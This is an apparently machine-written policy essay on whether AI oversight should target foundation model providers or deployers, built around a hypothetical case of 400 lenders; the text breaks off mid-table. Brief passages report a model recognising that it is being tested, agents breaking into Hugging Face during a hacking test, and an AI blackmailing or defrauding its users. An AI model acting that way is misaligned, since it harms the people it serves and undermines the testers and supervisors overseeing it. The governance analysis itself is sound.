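# Should AI oversight sit with foundation model providers or with each deployer?

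## The AI supply chain and the two places oversight can sit

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others adapt to many tasks. The EU's legal term for it is "general-purpose AI model". A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most widely used ones, and banks, hospitals, employers and software firms run their own AI systems on them. The same model may summarise loan files for a bank and draft discharge letters for a hospital. A public authority can therefore set rules for the company that trained the model or for the organisation that deploys it.

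The provider is the company that trains a foundation model and makes it available. The deployer is the organisation, such as the bank, that uses an AI system in its own work. Often a third firm, the downstream developer, sits between them and modifies the provider's model or builds a product on it. "Upstream" means nearer to the training of the model, and "downstream" nearer to its use.

### From training to use

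The provider makes the earliest decisions. It chooses the training data, trains the model on very large numbers of chips, and teaches it which requests to refuse. It decides how to test the model, when to release it and when to retire an old version. It also decides whether customers can use the model only through an online interface or can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

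Most models then run in data centres that belong to a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. Nearly all AI systems in use depend on such companies for computing, storage and networks, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who holds a stake in these supply chains. The cloud company decides where the model runs, how to secure it and which models its catalogue offers. Sometimes it also sells access to the model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports, from public documents, that the Chinese company ByteDance got access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft Azure. A firm that uses a model may therefore have no contract with the firm that trained it.

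The downstream developer turns the general model into a product. It may fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Or it may leave the model unchanged and build scaffolding around it: written instructions, links to databases, and software that lets the model work through a task in several steps. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites earlier technical work showing that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. This low cost helps explain why so many firms do it. The paper also notes that Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from just over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year.

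The provider sometimes stays involved at this stage. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as joint production, in which the provider supplies the model and computing power and the downstream firm supplies data and knowledge of its field. It gives the example of two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data.

The deployer, last in the supply chain, decides what the system is for, which people it will affect, what information staff feed into it, whether anyone checks the output, and when to switch it off.

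Real supply chains are less orderly than this sequence, and Cen and colleagues conclude that "network" describes them better than "chain" because one company can hold several roles at once. OpenAI, for example, does research, provides models and runs its own chatbot. The terms for these roles also vary. The EU AI Act uses a separate term, "system provider", for whoever puts a finished AI system on the market under its own name, often the downstream developer. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the firm that adapts the model the "deployer" and the bank the "user", whereas under the Act the bank is the deployer.

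### An invented example: 400 lenders

In a hypothetical case, four hundred lenders use AI assistants to handle consumer loan applications. An assistant reads the application, payslips and bank statements, writes a summary, and recommends approving the loan, refusing it or asking for more documents. Several software firms sell these assistants, and all of them built their products on the same provider's model.

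| Party | Its part in the example | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Trained the model and sells access to it | Training data, refusals, when a new version replaces the old one |
| Cloud company | Runs the model on its servers | Location, security, recovery from an outage |
| Software firms (downstream developers) | Adapted the model: some fine-tuned it on old loan files, others only wrote instructions and connected it to credit databases | The assistant's instructions, data and tools, and which settings lenders can change |
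| Lenders (deployers) | Configured the assistant and use it | Lending criteria, which loans it handles, whether a loan officer reviews each recommendation |
| Applicants | Live with the result | Nothing; they may not know that a model took part |

If the provider releases a new version that misreads the payslips of people with two jobs, every assistant may inherit the fault, and 400 lenders may start to turn down the same kind of applicant in the same week. If, to save money, a single lender stops its loan officers from reviewing recommendations, the damage stays with that lender's customers, and the provider has no obvious way of finding out. A software firm that fine-tunes the model badly affects only the lenders that bought its product.

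### Oversight and liability

Oversight is a public authority's power to set duties, obtain information, inspect and sanction, while liability is a duty to compensate after harm, which courts decide. If a lender stops reviewing the assistant's recommendations, a supervisor can order the lender to resume the reviews before anyone loses a loan, whereas a court will normally act only after an applicant has suffered a loss and sued.

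In his classic paper *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell named four factors that decide between liability and regulatory oversight: whether the authority or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether they would face a lawsuit at all, and what each method costs to run. In the case of the 400 lenders, the provider and the software firms know far more about their products than an authority does, which favours liability. But a small software firm could not compensate the customers of dozens of lenders, and an applicant who never learns that a model took part will not sue anyone, which both favour oversight. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that neither method alone reduces risk to the right level, and that using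 them together is generally better.

Writers on AI have reached similar conclusions from opposite starting points. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) sets out the case for acting early, partly because harms from AI, like harms to privacy or public health, can stay latent for a time, during which nobody has grounds to sue. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even very detailed rules cannot anticipate harms that appear only once a system is in use, and that the law needs remedies for harms after they occur.

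It is uncertain how well those remedies will work for foundation models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an early test. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the case raises the difficulty of applying laws written for human conduct to breaches by AI agents after they have happened.

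The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), extends liability without proof of fault to software. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the product. A foundation model inside a loan assistant looks much like a component, but national courts have little experience with these rules yet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law, and in June about a third of them had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

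### Three ways to place oversight

An authority can supervise the foundation model providers. There are few of them, they have money and technical staff, and one correction to a model can reach every product built on it. But a provider cannot see how 400 lenders have configured their assistants, and a downstream developer can undo the provider's safeguards.

It can hold each deployer responsible instead. The lender knows what the assistant is for and whom it affects, and financial supervisors already have authority over lenders. But a lender may be held responsible for faults in a model it did not train and cannot inspect, and 400 lenders would each have to look for the same fault separately.

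Regulation can also divide the duties so that each party answers for what it controls. This matches duties to abilities better than either of the other arrangements, but it can leave gaps. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a "many-hands problem", in which knowledge and control are so scattered that no participant sees the whole risk or answers for it. Its example is the outside firms that supply the tools an AI agent uses. They are neither model providers nor system providers under the EU AI Act, so the Act leaves most of their role to private contracts.

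Whichever of these an authority picks, it must also decide who oversees the software firms. Supervising only providers leaves them to police the firms that modify their models, while supervising only deployers leaves that job to the lenders, through their purchasing contracts. Williams and colleagues studied this middle group and expect that it will be necessary to require providers to limit the risks of modification. They would place direct duties only on downstream developers that could still raise risk to an unacceptable level, because downstream developers are numerous and varied, and many are small.

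### Why the question arises now

Until a few years ago, most of the AI that regulators dealt with did one job. A credit-scoring system, for example, learned from past loans whose outcomes the lender already knew. Its maker could test it by holding back some of those loans, having it predict their outcomes, and counting the errors. The maker and the lender often worked together on the design. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) observes that both knew the system's purpose and so could foresee most of what might go wrong. It therefore mattered less which of them the law addressed.

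A foundation model is trained differently. A language model, for example, is trained to fill in missing words across an enormous body of text, and it develops the ability to do particular jobs as a result. There is no single task to test it against. Knowledge of the model and knowledge of its use are now split between companies, because another firm can fine-tune the model without knowing how the provider built it, and the provider doesn't need to know what the fine-tuning is for.

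Wang and colleagues identify two legal consequences. Liability generally covers only foreseeable harm, which is why telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people plan by telephone. Under an American rule called the component parts doctrine, the supplier of a part is liable if the part was defective, if fitting it into the product made it defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in fitting it. To apply that rule, a court must distinguish the part from the whole, but once a software firm has fine-tuned a model, nobody can cleanly separate the firm's contribution from the provider's.

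The argument from foresight has limits. A provider that sells to banks can foresee that its model will help decide on loans, even if it cannot foresee one lender's settings. Wang and colleagues would generally aim regulation at uses and their consequences, but they do not exempt providers. They stress that providers keep control over what they release and that a great many firms depend on a few providers.

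Agentic AI widens the gap because an AI agent receives a goal and chooses the steps itself. It can use other software, enlist other AI systems and carry out transactions. The loan assistant would become an agent if it requested missing documents, consulted the credit databases and sent out the refusals without a loan officer. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation has always rested on the assumption that whoever controls an activity can answer for it. In their view, agents weaken that assumption because the lender sets the goal but no longer chooses the steps.

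Gardhouse and colleagues describe a small trial in 2025 in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending business. After the company improved the model and the tools for overseeing it, the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal. One informal trial with models that are now old can't show how often such things happen, but it does show that good results in one workplace may not carry over to the next. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle questions of safety before the model leaves the provider.

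Reed and colleagues conclude that regulation aimed only at the organisation using the AI is unlikely to work. They would keep that organisation chiefly responsible but extend accountability to suppliers that helped to create the risk. Microsoft, which supplies both cloud services and AI models, funded their research, though the conclusion does not obviously favour the company. Reed and colleagues differ from Wang and colleagues mostly in emphasis, over how much a provider can usefully do about a harm when it does not know how its model is being used.

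### The questions a decision-maker has to answer

That disagreement is too broad to settle in one step, but it breaks down into narrower questions. The answers to the earlier ones limit which answers to the later ones make sense.

1. Who holds the information that a supervisor needs, and can the supervisor get it from them?
2. Which party is able to prevent which harm? The misread payslips and the missing loan officers may call for different answers.
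3. How many deployers would one failure reach, and how quickly could they switch to something else?
4. If the law puts a duty or liability on one side, does the other side take more care or less?
5. How do existing laws, above all the EU AI Act, already divide the duties between provider and deployer?
6. What can two financial regimes that supervise critical suppliers directly teach? One is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, and the other is the UK's critical third parties regime.
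7. Would supervision of that kind suit the companies that train AI models, given that its designers had disruptions to service mainly in mind?

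## Finding out who holds the information a supervisor needs

Suppose a supervisor notices that lenders are refusing an unusual number of applicants with two jobs. To trace the cause, the supervisor would want to know what data the model learned from, how well it read payslips in testing, whether the provider had recently changed it, which lenders use it to assess loans, and what happened to the people they refused. No single company in the supply chain could answer all of this. For the 400 lenders, the information is divided roughly as follows.

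| Information | Who holds it | What that party does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and test results | The provider, and the software firm for any fine-tuning it did | How the model performs on real loan files, which the lenders keep |
| Known limits | The provider for the model in general, the software firm for its assistant | Weaknesses that appear only with one lender's settings or customers |
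| Model changes | The provider | What a change does to each product built on the model |
| Incidents | Each party in part: the provider logs faults in its service, the lender receives complaints | Whether other firms have met the same fault |
| Actual uses | The lender, and to some extent the software firm | What the other 399 lenders do |
| Outcomes for applicants | The lender, for the loans it grants | Whether the people it refused would have repaid |

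No disclosure rule can reveal whether the refused applicants would have repaid, because nobody knows. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, so wrongful and sensible refusals look the same in its records. The problem is milder for incidents, where the information exists but is scattered. Four hundred lenders might each receive two or three odd complaints and ignore them, and only someone who collected the complaints would see a pattern. A supervisor has to produce this information itself, by gathering reports from many firms or by having lenders run test applications through their systems.

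### What deployers know about the models they buy

Good recent evidence on deployers comes from UK finance, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority regularly survey firms about AI. Their fourth survey is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of third-party AI systems, while 77% had deep knowledge of systems they had developed themselves. For third-party systems, 81% relied on contracts and vendor assurance, meaning the supplier's own statements about its product.

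The regulators also asked firms what they found hard to govern, and the most common answer, from 54% of respondents, was applying model risk management to vendors' models. In model risk management, a bank lists the models it relies on, has people who did not build them check that they work, and monitors them for errors in use. The checking is difficult when the supplier doesn't share the design and test data. The next most common answer, at 49%, was overseeing systems that third parties supply or influence. Limited transparency was a major constraint on adopting third-party AI for 34% of respondents.

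The firms described themselves, and each decided what "deep knowledge" meant. Wraight gives no sample size, though about 120 firms took part in the previous round, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The survey covers every kind of AI, and foundation models accounted for only 17% of uses in that previous round, so many of the 2026 answers may concern older tools such as fraud detectors. The gap in understanding is probably wider for foundation models because their makers, unlike the maker of a fraud detector, did not build them for one particular job.

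At three Bank of England roundtables in late 2025, several participants from banks and insurers said that the traditional way of validating a model, by understanding how it turns inputs into outputs, would stop working as generative AI and agents spread. They wanted risk teams to rely more on testing whole systems, monitoring results and limiting what a system may do.

The AI Consortium, a forum of banks, technology companies and academics that the Bank of England runs with the FCA, discussed a related complaint in February 2026. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members describe firms that know little about a model's design, its changes in performance or its update schedule, and vendors that alter their products at short notice. The discussion was interim, and members spoke for themselves. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft also have members in the consortium,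 but the minutes do not show who made which remark.

A lender can get around some of this by testing. It can keep a few hundred old applications whose correct readings it knows, including some from people with two jobs, and run them through the assistant after every update. It can then catch the payslip fault without knowing how the provider trained the model. But it has to know that there was an update, and it will find only the faults it thought to look for. Consortium members also thought that smaller firms were more comfortable relying on third-party AI, and that the pressure to adopt it quickly made it hard for them to build skills and governance. Smaller lenders may therefore need these tests most but be the least likely to run them.

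### What providers cannot see

When a lender uses a model through the provider's own online service, every request passes through computers that the provider controls or rents, but contracts limit what the provider can learn from those requests. Business customers commonly get terms that restrict how long the provider keeps their requests, who may read them and whether it may train on them. Some large customers get terms under which the provider keeps almost nothing. A bank has good reason to insist on such terms, because its requests contain applicants' payslips and bank statements. A supervisor that wanted providers to watch their customers more closely would have to accept less confidentiality for the applicants it hopes to protect.

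When a cloud company resells a model, the provider sees less of how it is used and may learn little beyond how much use to bill for. Amazon set up Bedrock, its service for renting out models, so that providers have no access to customers' requests or the models' answers.

The provider of an openly released model may see nothing of how people use it. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama 4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3 and run them on private servers, and neither company can count or recall the copies in use.

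Even a provider with complete logs would not see the lender's decision. The log might contain a summary of an application and a recommendation to refuse it, but the lender's files record whether a loan officer overruled the recommendation, what interest rate the applicant paid and whether anyone complained. The provider could use automated tools to find what share of its traffic concerns lending, but not which of those exchanges ended in a refusal.

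### What providers publish

Providers differ widely in how much of what they know they publish. The most systematic measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave thirteen companies scores out of 100. A company earns a point for each listed item it publishes about how it built its main model, how the model works and how people use it.

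The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each and shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce them. None of the thirteen companies disclosed much about its models' effects on society, the information that would matter most to a supervisor of lenders.

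Part of the fall probably reflects a harder test, because the team added items on data collection, use and monitoring, and scored several companies for the first time. Companies' cooperation may also have affected the results. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* explains that seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted reports on their own models, while the team compiled the reports for the other six, including Anthropic. The Index counts only what a company tells the public, so a bank that signs a confidentiality agreement may learn more. A low score on use may also mean that the provider doesn't know how customers use its model.

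Business customers may get more information from their suppliers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the four firms that sell only to other businesses about five times as many points, on average, as the other nine on questions about how a company built its model. But four firms are a very small group, and IBM's score raises their average. Stanford HAI attributes the overall pattern to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and sees little effect from industry-wide incentives. If that is right, a regulator cannot count on the market to bring the other companies up to IBM's level.

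### Passing the information on

The most obvious remedy is documentation, where the provider tells its customers how it trained and tested the model and what the model does badly, and the software firms add the same for their own products. The EU AI Act already requires some of this. Documentation helps a software firm choose a model and design around its weaknesses, but it helps less with the payslip problem, because the provider writes about the model in general and may never have tested payslips from two employers.

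At the Bank of England's roundtables, firms said that contract talks with AI suppliers were slow because some suppliers didn't know what regulated firms have to ask for. Several suggested that the Bank bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for suppliers. Some thought the market would eventually produce such standards, but with drawbacks in the meantime. The firms stood to benefit from the proposal, since it would shift work to their suppliers, and most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules for themselves. Even so, common terms would probably help small lenders, which have little chance of negotiating individually with a large provider.

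Giving notice of model changes would be less of a burden, and it would make the lenders' own tests far more useful. If the provider announces a new version two weeks ahead and keeps the old one running until then, a lender can run past loan applications through the new version and delay the switch if the results get worse. Deciding what counts as a change is harder. Providers adjust filters and standing instructions as well as the model itself, sometimes in a hurry to stop an attack, and advance notice of that kind of fix could help the attacker.

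A contract can also give the lender audit rights to inspect the supplier's records and sometimes its premises. Having 400 lenders audit the same provider separately would be wasteful, and few of them could interpret what they found. Roundtable participants saw a shortage of AI expertise as one possible reason their risk departments were slow to approve AI projects. Audit rights make more sense when one competent auditor acts for many lenders, or when the supervisor does the inspecting.

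Incident reports work differently because they go to an authority that can compare them. Ten lenders reporting misread payslips in the same week would point to a common cause, provided each report names the underlying model. A lender that bought its assistant from a software firm may not know which model that is, or which version was running when the incident happened. The AI Consortium minutes mention a joint effort with a financial industry taskforce to clarify what AI systems depend on, from hardware and data to the foundation model, and an incident reporting scheme would need that groundwork.

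### Placing evaluators inside the developer

All of these routes depend on the provider having noticed a problem and written it down. An outside evaluator who works inside the company can look for problems that its own staff missed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the older practice of having outsiders test a finished model shortly before release misses too much. A model may do harm inside the company long before then, and many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

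Apollo Research's main example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Apollo Research thinks no test of a final version could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research does this kind of evaluation itself, so it has a stake in the conclusion, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on who makes it.

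Anthropic and OpenAI gave such evaluators access in autumn 2026, on different terms. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their conclusions.

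A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each has its own assignment, and two have published their terms in some detail: Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

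| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Transluce | OpenAI with Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | A handful of models, at least one for internal use only, plus selected tests and records, for six weeks | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers, for a team of six over four months |
| Publication | METR publishes its assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results about internal-only models | Two reports; remarks by staff stay out unless OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo establishes the point independently |
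| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information; METR may disclose this and say whether its findings depended on what is missing | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may say if this mattered | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |

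The widest difference is in access, which Transluce itself warns is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members. In return, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. He adds that Goodfire's assignment, whose main audience is OpenAI's researchers, looks much like contract work.

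The two companies are closer on redaction than their announcements might suggest, and Anthropic's terms have already been tried. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list what it had to leave out, so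 readers know that evidence is missing but cannot weigh it. Most of the work took place before the October announcement, so later assessments may turn out differently.

Anthropic stated in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version put the central estimate only slightly under two and called a higher true figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would have had little basis for that judgement.

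In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outside verdicts can be relied on much yet, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether people might lose control of an AI system, and companies do not make standardised claims that an evaluator could confirm or reject. She therefore wants the evidence itself made available, so that other researchers can debate it and standards can develop. Anthropic's worry that full publication could help competitors and malicious actors is a real objection. A public supervisor could ease this conflict because it can read confidential material without publishing it, and a law could stop the provider from choosing what the supervisor sees. However, outsiders could not check the supervisor's conclusions either, so Cotra's objection would still apply to them.

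Embedded evaluation is also voluntary for now, and it covers a narrow range of questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the practice may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The evaluators are studying deception, monitoring and the pace of research, so a financial supervisor would not learn from their work whether a loan assistant misreads payslips.

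### Does holding the information settle who to supervise?

Placing oversight with whoever holds the information has some advantages. The holder can answer follow-up questions and usually has the expertise to interpret its own data. Detail also gets lost when information is passed on. A provider may run thousands of tests and describe them in a few pages, which the software firm then reduces to a paragraph for the lender. METR's experience with the two versions of Anthropic's report suggests that even a careful public summary can leave out an important doubt.

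But supervising whoever holds the information does little to help a decision-maker choose between the provider and the lender. The provider holds the test results and the lender holds the loan outcomes, so the authority would have to supervise both. Who holds what also depends partly on existing rules. Lenders keep records of complaints partly because financial regulators require it. A legislator could just as well require lenders to record which version of a model produced each recommendation, or require providers to keep a public log of changes. If a fairly cheap rule could move the information, its current location is a poor guide to where oversight should sit.

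How easy the rule would be to follow depends on the information it covers. A provider can pass on update dates, model names, test scores and incident counts without coming under continuous supervision. It is much harder to pass on the ability to run a new experiment on an unreleased model or to question the engineer who trained it, so someone has to visit the provider to do these things. Someone has to visit the deployer too, because a loan officer who approves every recommendation after three seconds will look like a diligent reviewer in most written reports.

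The supervisor also needs some authority to enforce disclosure duties. If 81% of firms rely on vendor assurance and contracts, and neither they nor their supervisor can check what the vendor says, a rule that only produces more assurances will improve little. This is a serious weakness in any arrangement that gives the supervisor power over deployers alone. A power to demand records from providers, verify a sample and penalise false statements might be enough for much of what a financial supervisor wants to know, without full supervision involving regular inspections and approval of providers' plans. In the payslip case, the supervisor would need the lenders' records to see that something was wrong and the provider's change log to find out why. It could obtain both before anyone had settled whether the lenders or the provider should have prevented the fault.

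## Sorting risks by who can prevent them

Lawmakers have argued for years over whether AI rules should apply to the organisations that use models or the companies that build them. Both sides have convincing examples, largely because they have different risks in mind. For instance, only the lender can correct a loan officer who stops reading files, but a model that could help someone break into a bank's computers is dangerous before any lender has bought it.

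### The case for regulating uses

The same error can be harmless in one workplace and serious in another. Suppose the loan assistant misreads one payslip in fifty. A lender whose staff check every figure will lose a few minutes correcting the mistake, but a lender that refuses applicants automatically will wrongly turn some people down. A financial supervisor can see this difference by visiting the lenders, but a provider can't see it from the error rate alone.

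UK policy rests on this reasoning. In a January debate, a minister told the House of Lords that the UK regulates most AI systems at the point of use, through existing regulators that know the risks in their own sectors (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A month later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that existing law gives a firm the same responsibilities whatever statistical technique it uses (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). His department had told the committee that organisations deploying AI "remain accountable for discriminatory outputs".

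In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Matt Perault (2025) of the venture capital firm a16z points out that American lawmakers left the technical protocols behind websites and email alone and held people liable for what they did with them. Lawmakers likewise don't regulate how hammers are made because someone might use one as a weapon. He adds that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance and a start-up cannot, so rules on development would protect the leading companies. He would rather train prosecutors and help agencies share information. His firm invests in AI start-ups and would benefit from the policy he recommends.

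Some people who build models have made similar arguments. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who thought that a model's creator, like the maker of a word processor, could not rule out harmful uses. Howard wanted rules for high-risk uses such as health care and criminal justice. Willison also quotes Arthur Mensch, head of the French model developer Mistral, who objected in 2023 to EU plans to regulate the "engine" of AI applications separately from its use.

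Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, considers it broadly feasible for a country to regulate AI applications at home but much harder to regulate development worldwide, partly because compliance is hard to verify. Fortune (2026) published a proposal to evaluate AI systems continuously in real use, on the grounds that no test before release can cover every task, tool and setting when some of the tools don't exist yet.

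The use-based approach depends on having a capable regulator in every sector that matters. A witness told the UK Parliament that employment, recruitment and large parts of the public sector, including benefits and tax administration, have none, and that very few rules apply to developing or fine-tuning AI. The approach also has a gap before deployment. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could block a dangerous system before anyone deployed it, he cited the legal conditions on automated decision-making, but acknowledged that many other regimes check compliance afterwards. She contrasted this with medicines, which need approval before sale. He answered that AI is more like the internet, and that the government's AI Security Institute already examines models before release. But the Institute can examine a model only if its developer agrees.

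Use-based rules can also be surprisingly burdensome. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines HB 1709, a bill that Texas seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system could materially affect someone's access to services or jobs. Under a literal reading, an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Deployers would also have had to answer technical questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan think even AI researchers might struggle with. A law like this could require each of the 400 lenders to assess the same model without having seen how the provider trained it.

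### The case for regulating developers

The main argument for placing oversight with foundation model providers is that a model can acquire a dangerous property during training. Its users will generally have little ability to detect this and may be harmed by it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an advanced AI system that blackmails or defrauds the people using it. A rule telling those people to use it responsibly would not protect them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also count between five and ten American firms at the frontier of AI development, few enough for a small team of specialists to follow closely.

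The law has to define which developers it covers, and the obvious way is by the models they train. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this approach was appealing because better models needed more chips and energy, which regulators could track, and because capabilities rose fairly predictably with the amount of computing.

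That relationship was already weakening. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers when it had more time to work on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. A threshold based on training would also miss a system of hundreds of small models working together.

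Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore base regulation on the company instead of the model, for example by covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They compare this with finance, where a bank's size helps determine its duties. A medicine usually stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. AI models are more like the bank's product because attackers keep finding new ways around their safeguards. Rules for the company could also cover theft of research secrets, sabotage by an employee, and models used only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not specify how strict the rules should be, and the options range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants receive.

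One objection is that a developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. They reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating connected companies as one, and that with so few firms involved, evasion would be easy to notice. They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers far below the limit. They think oversight of the largest firms would still be necessary in that case, but admit that they have no very good answer for the smaller developers.

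Critics of current US arrangements object that developers can set their own terms. ARI, an American advocacy group, contends that the three leading developers have all retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years. Some American proposals would create a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body with legal powers. The version published in Lawfare would bind every frontier developer and allow appeals to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. Opponents of the idea fear that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would stifle development. A Cato Institute discussion of a similar model describes the risks of frontier AI as "very much real" and existing government institutions as poorly equipped to evaluate them, although Cato is a libertarian think tank that doesn't usually call for more regulation.

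Even the UK has begun to consider regulating model developers. In September, a government spokesperson quoted in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) warned against assuming that existing rules will always be enough. In October, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers had proposed a clause giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In November, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The report also notes the obstacle that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction, and the open ones are difficult to control after release.

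Few people want rules only for model providers or only for deployers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that impact assessments could be sensible when a bank uses AI to decide on loans. The blogger oliritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, accepts that regulation at the point of use works well for some issues. It is more useful to identify those issues than to choose one kind of rule for every issue.

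### A test for sorting risks

For any particular risk, a legislator can ask:

1. Who can detect the problem before it does harm?
2. Who can change the outcome?
3. What would prevention cost that party, and what would everyone else lose?

The third question has a long history in the economics of accidents. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi used the term "cheapest cost avoider" for whoever can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. When deployers share a model, who that is depends on how many of them have the problem. Suppose the provider could correct a fault for £2 million, while each lender could guard against it for £20,000. If the fault affects all 400 lenders, separate precautions would cost £8 million, so the provider should act. Separate precautions would cost less than the provider's correction if the fault affected fewer than 100 lenders. For 50 lenders, they would cost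 £1 million.

A precaution can also hurt people who were doing no harm. If the provider made its model refuse all work on loan applications, one careless lender could no longer misuse it, but the other 399 would lose a useful tool. A rule that punishes providers for every misuse would encourage such refusals.

The next table applies the test to five possible faults in the lending example.

| Fault | Who can detect it | Who can change the outcome | Cost of prevention | Main duty |
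|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities: the model could help someone attack a bank's computers | The provider, with specialist tests | The provider, through training, filters or a delayed release | High, but mostly paid once per model | Provider |
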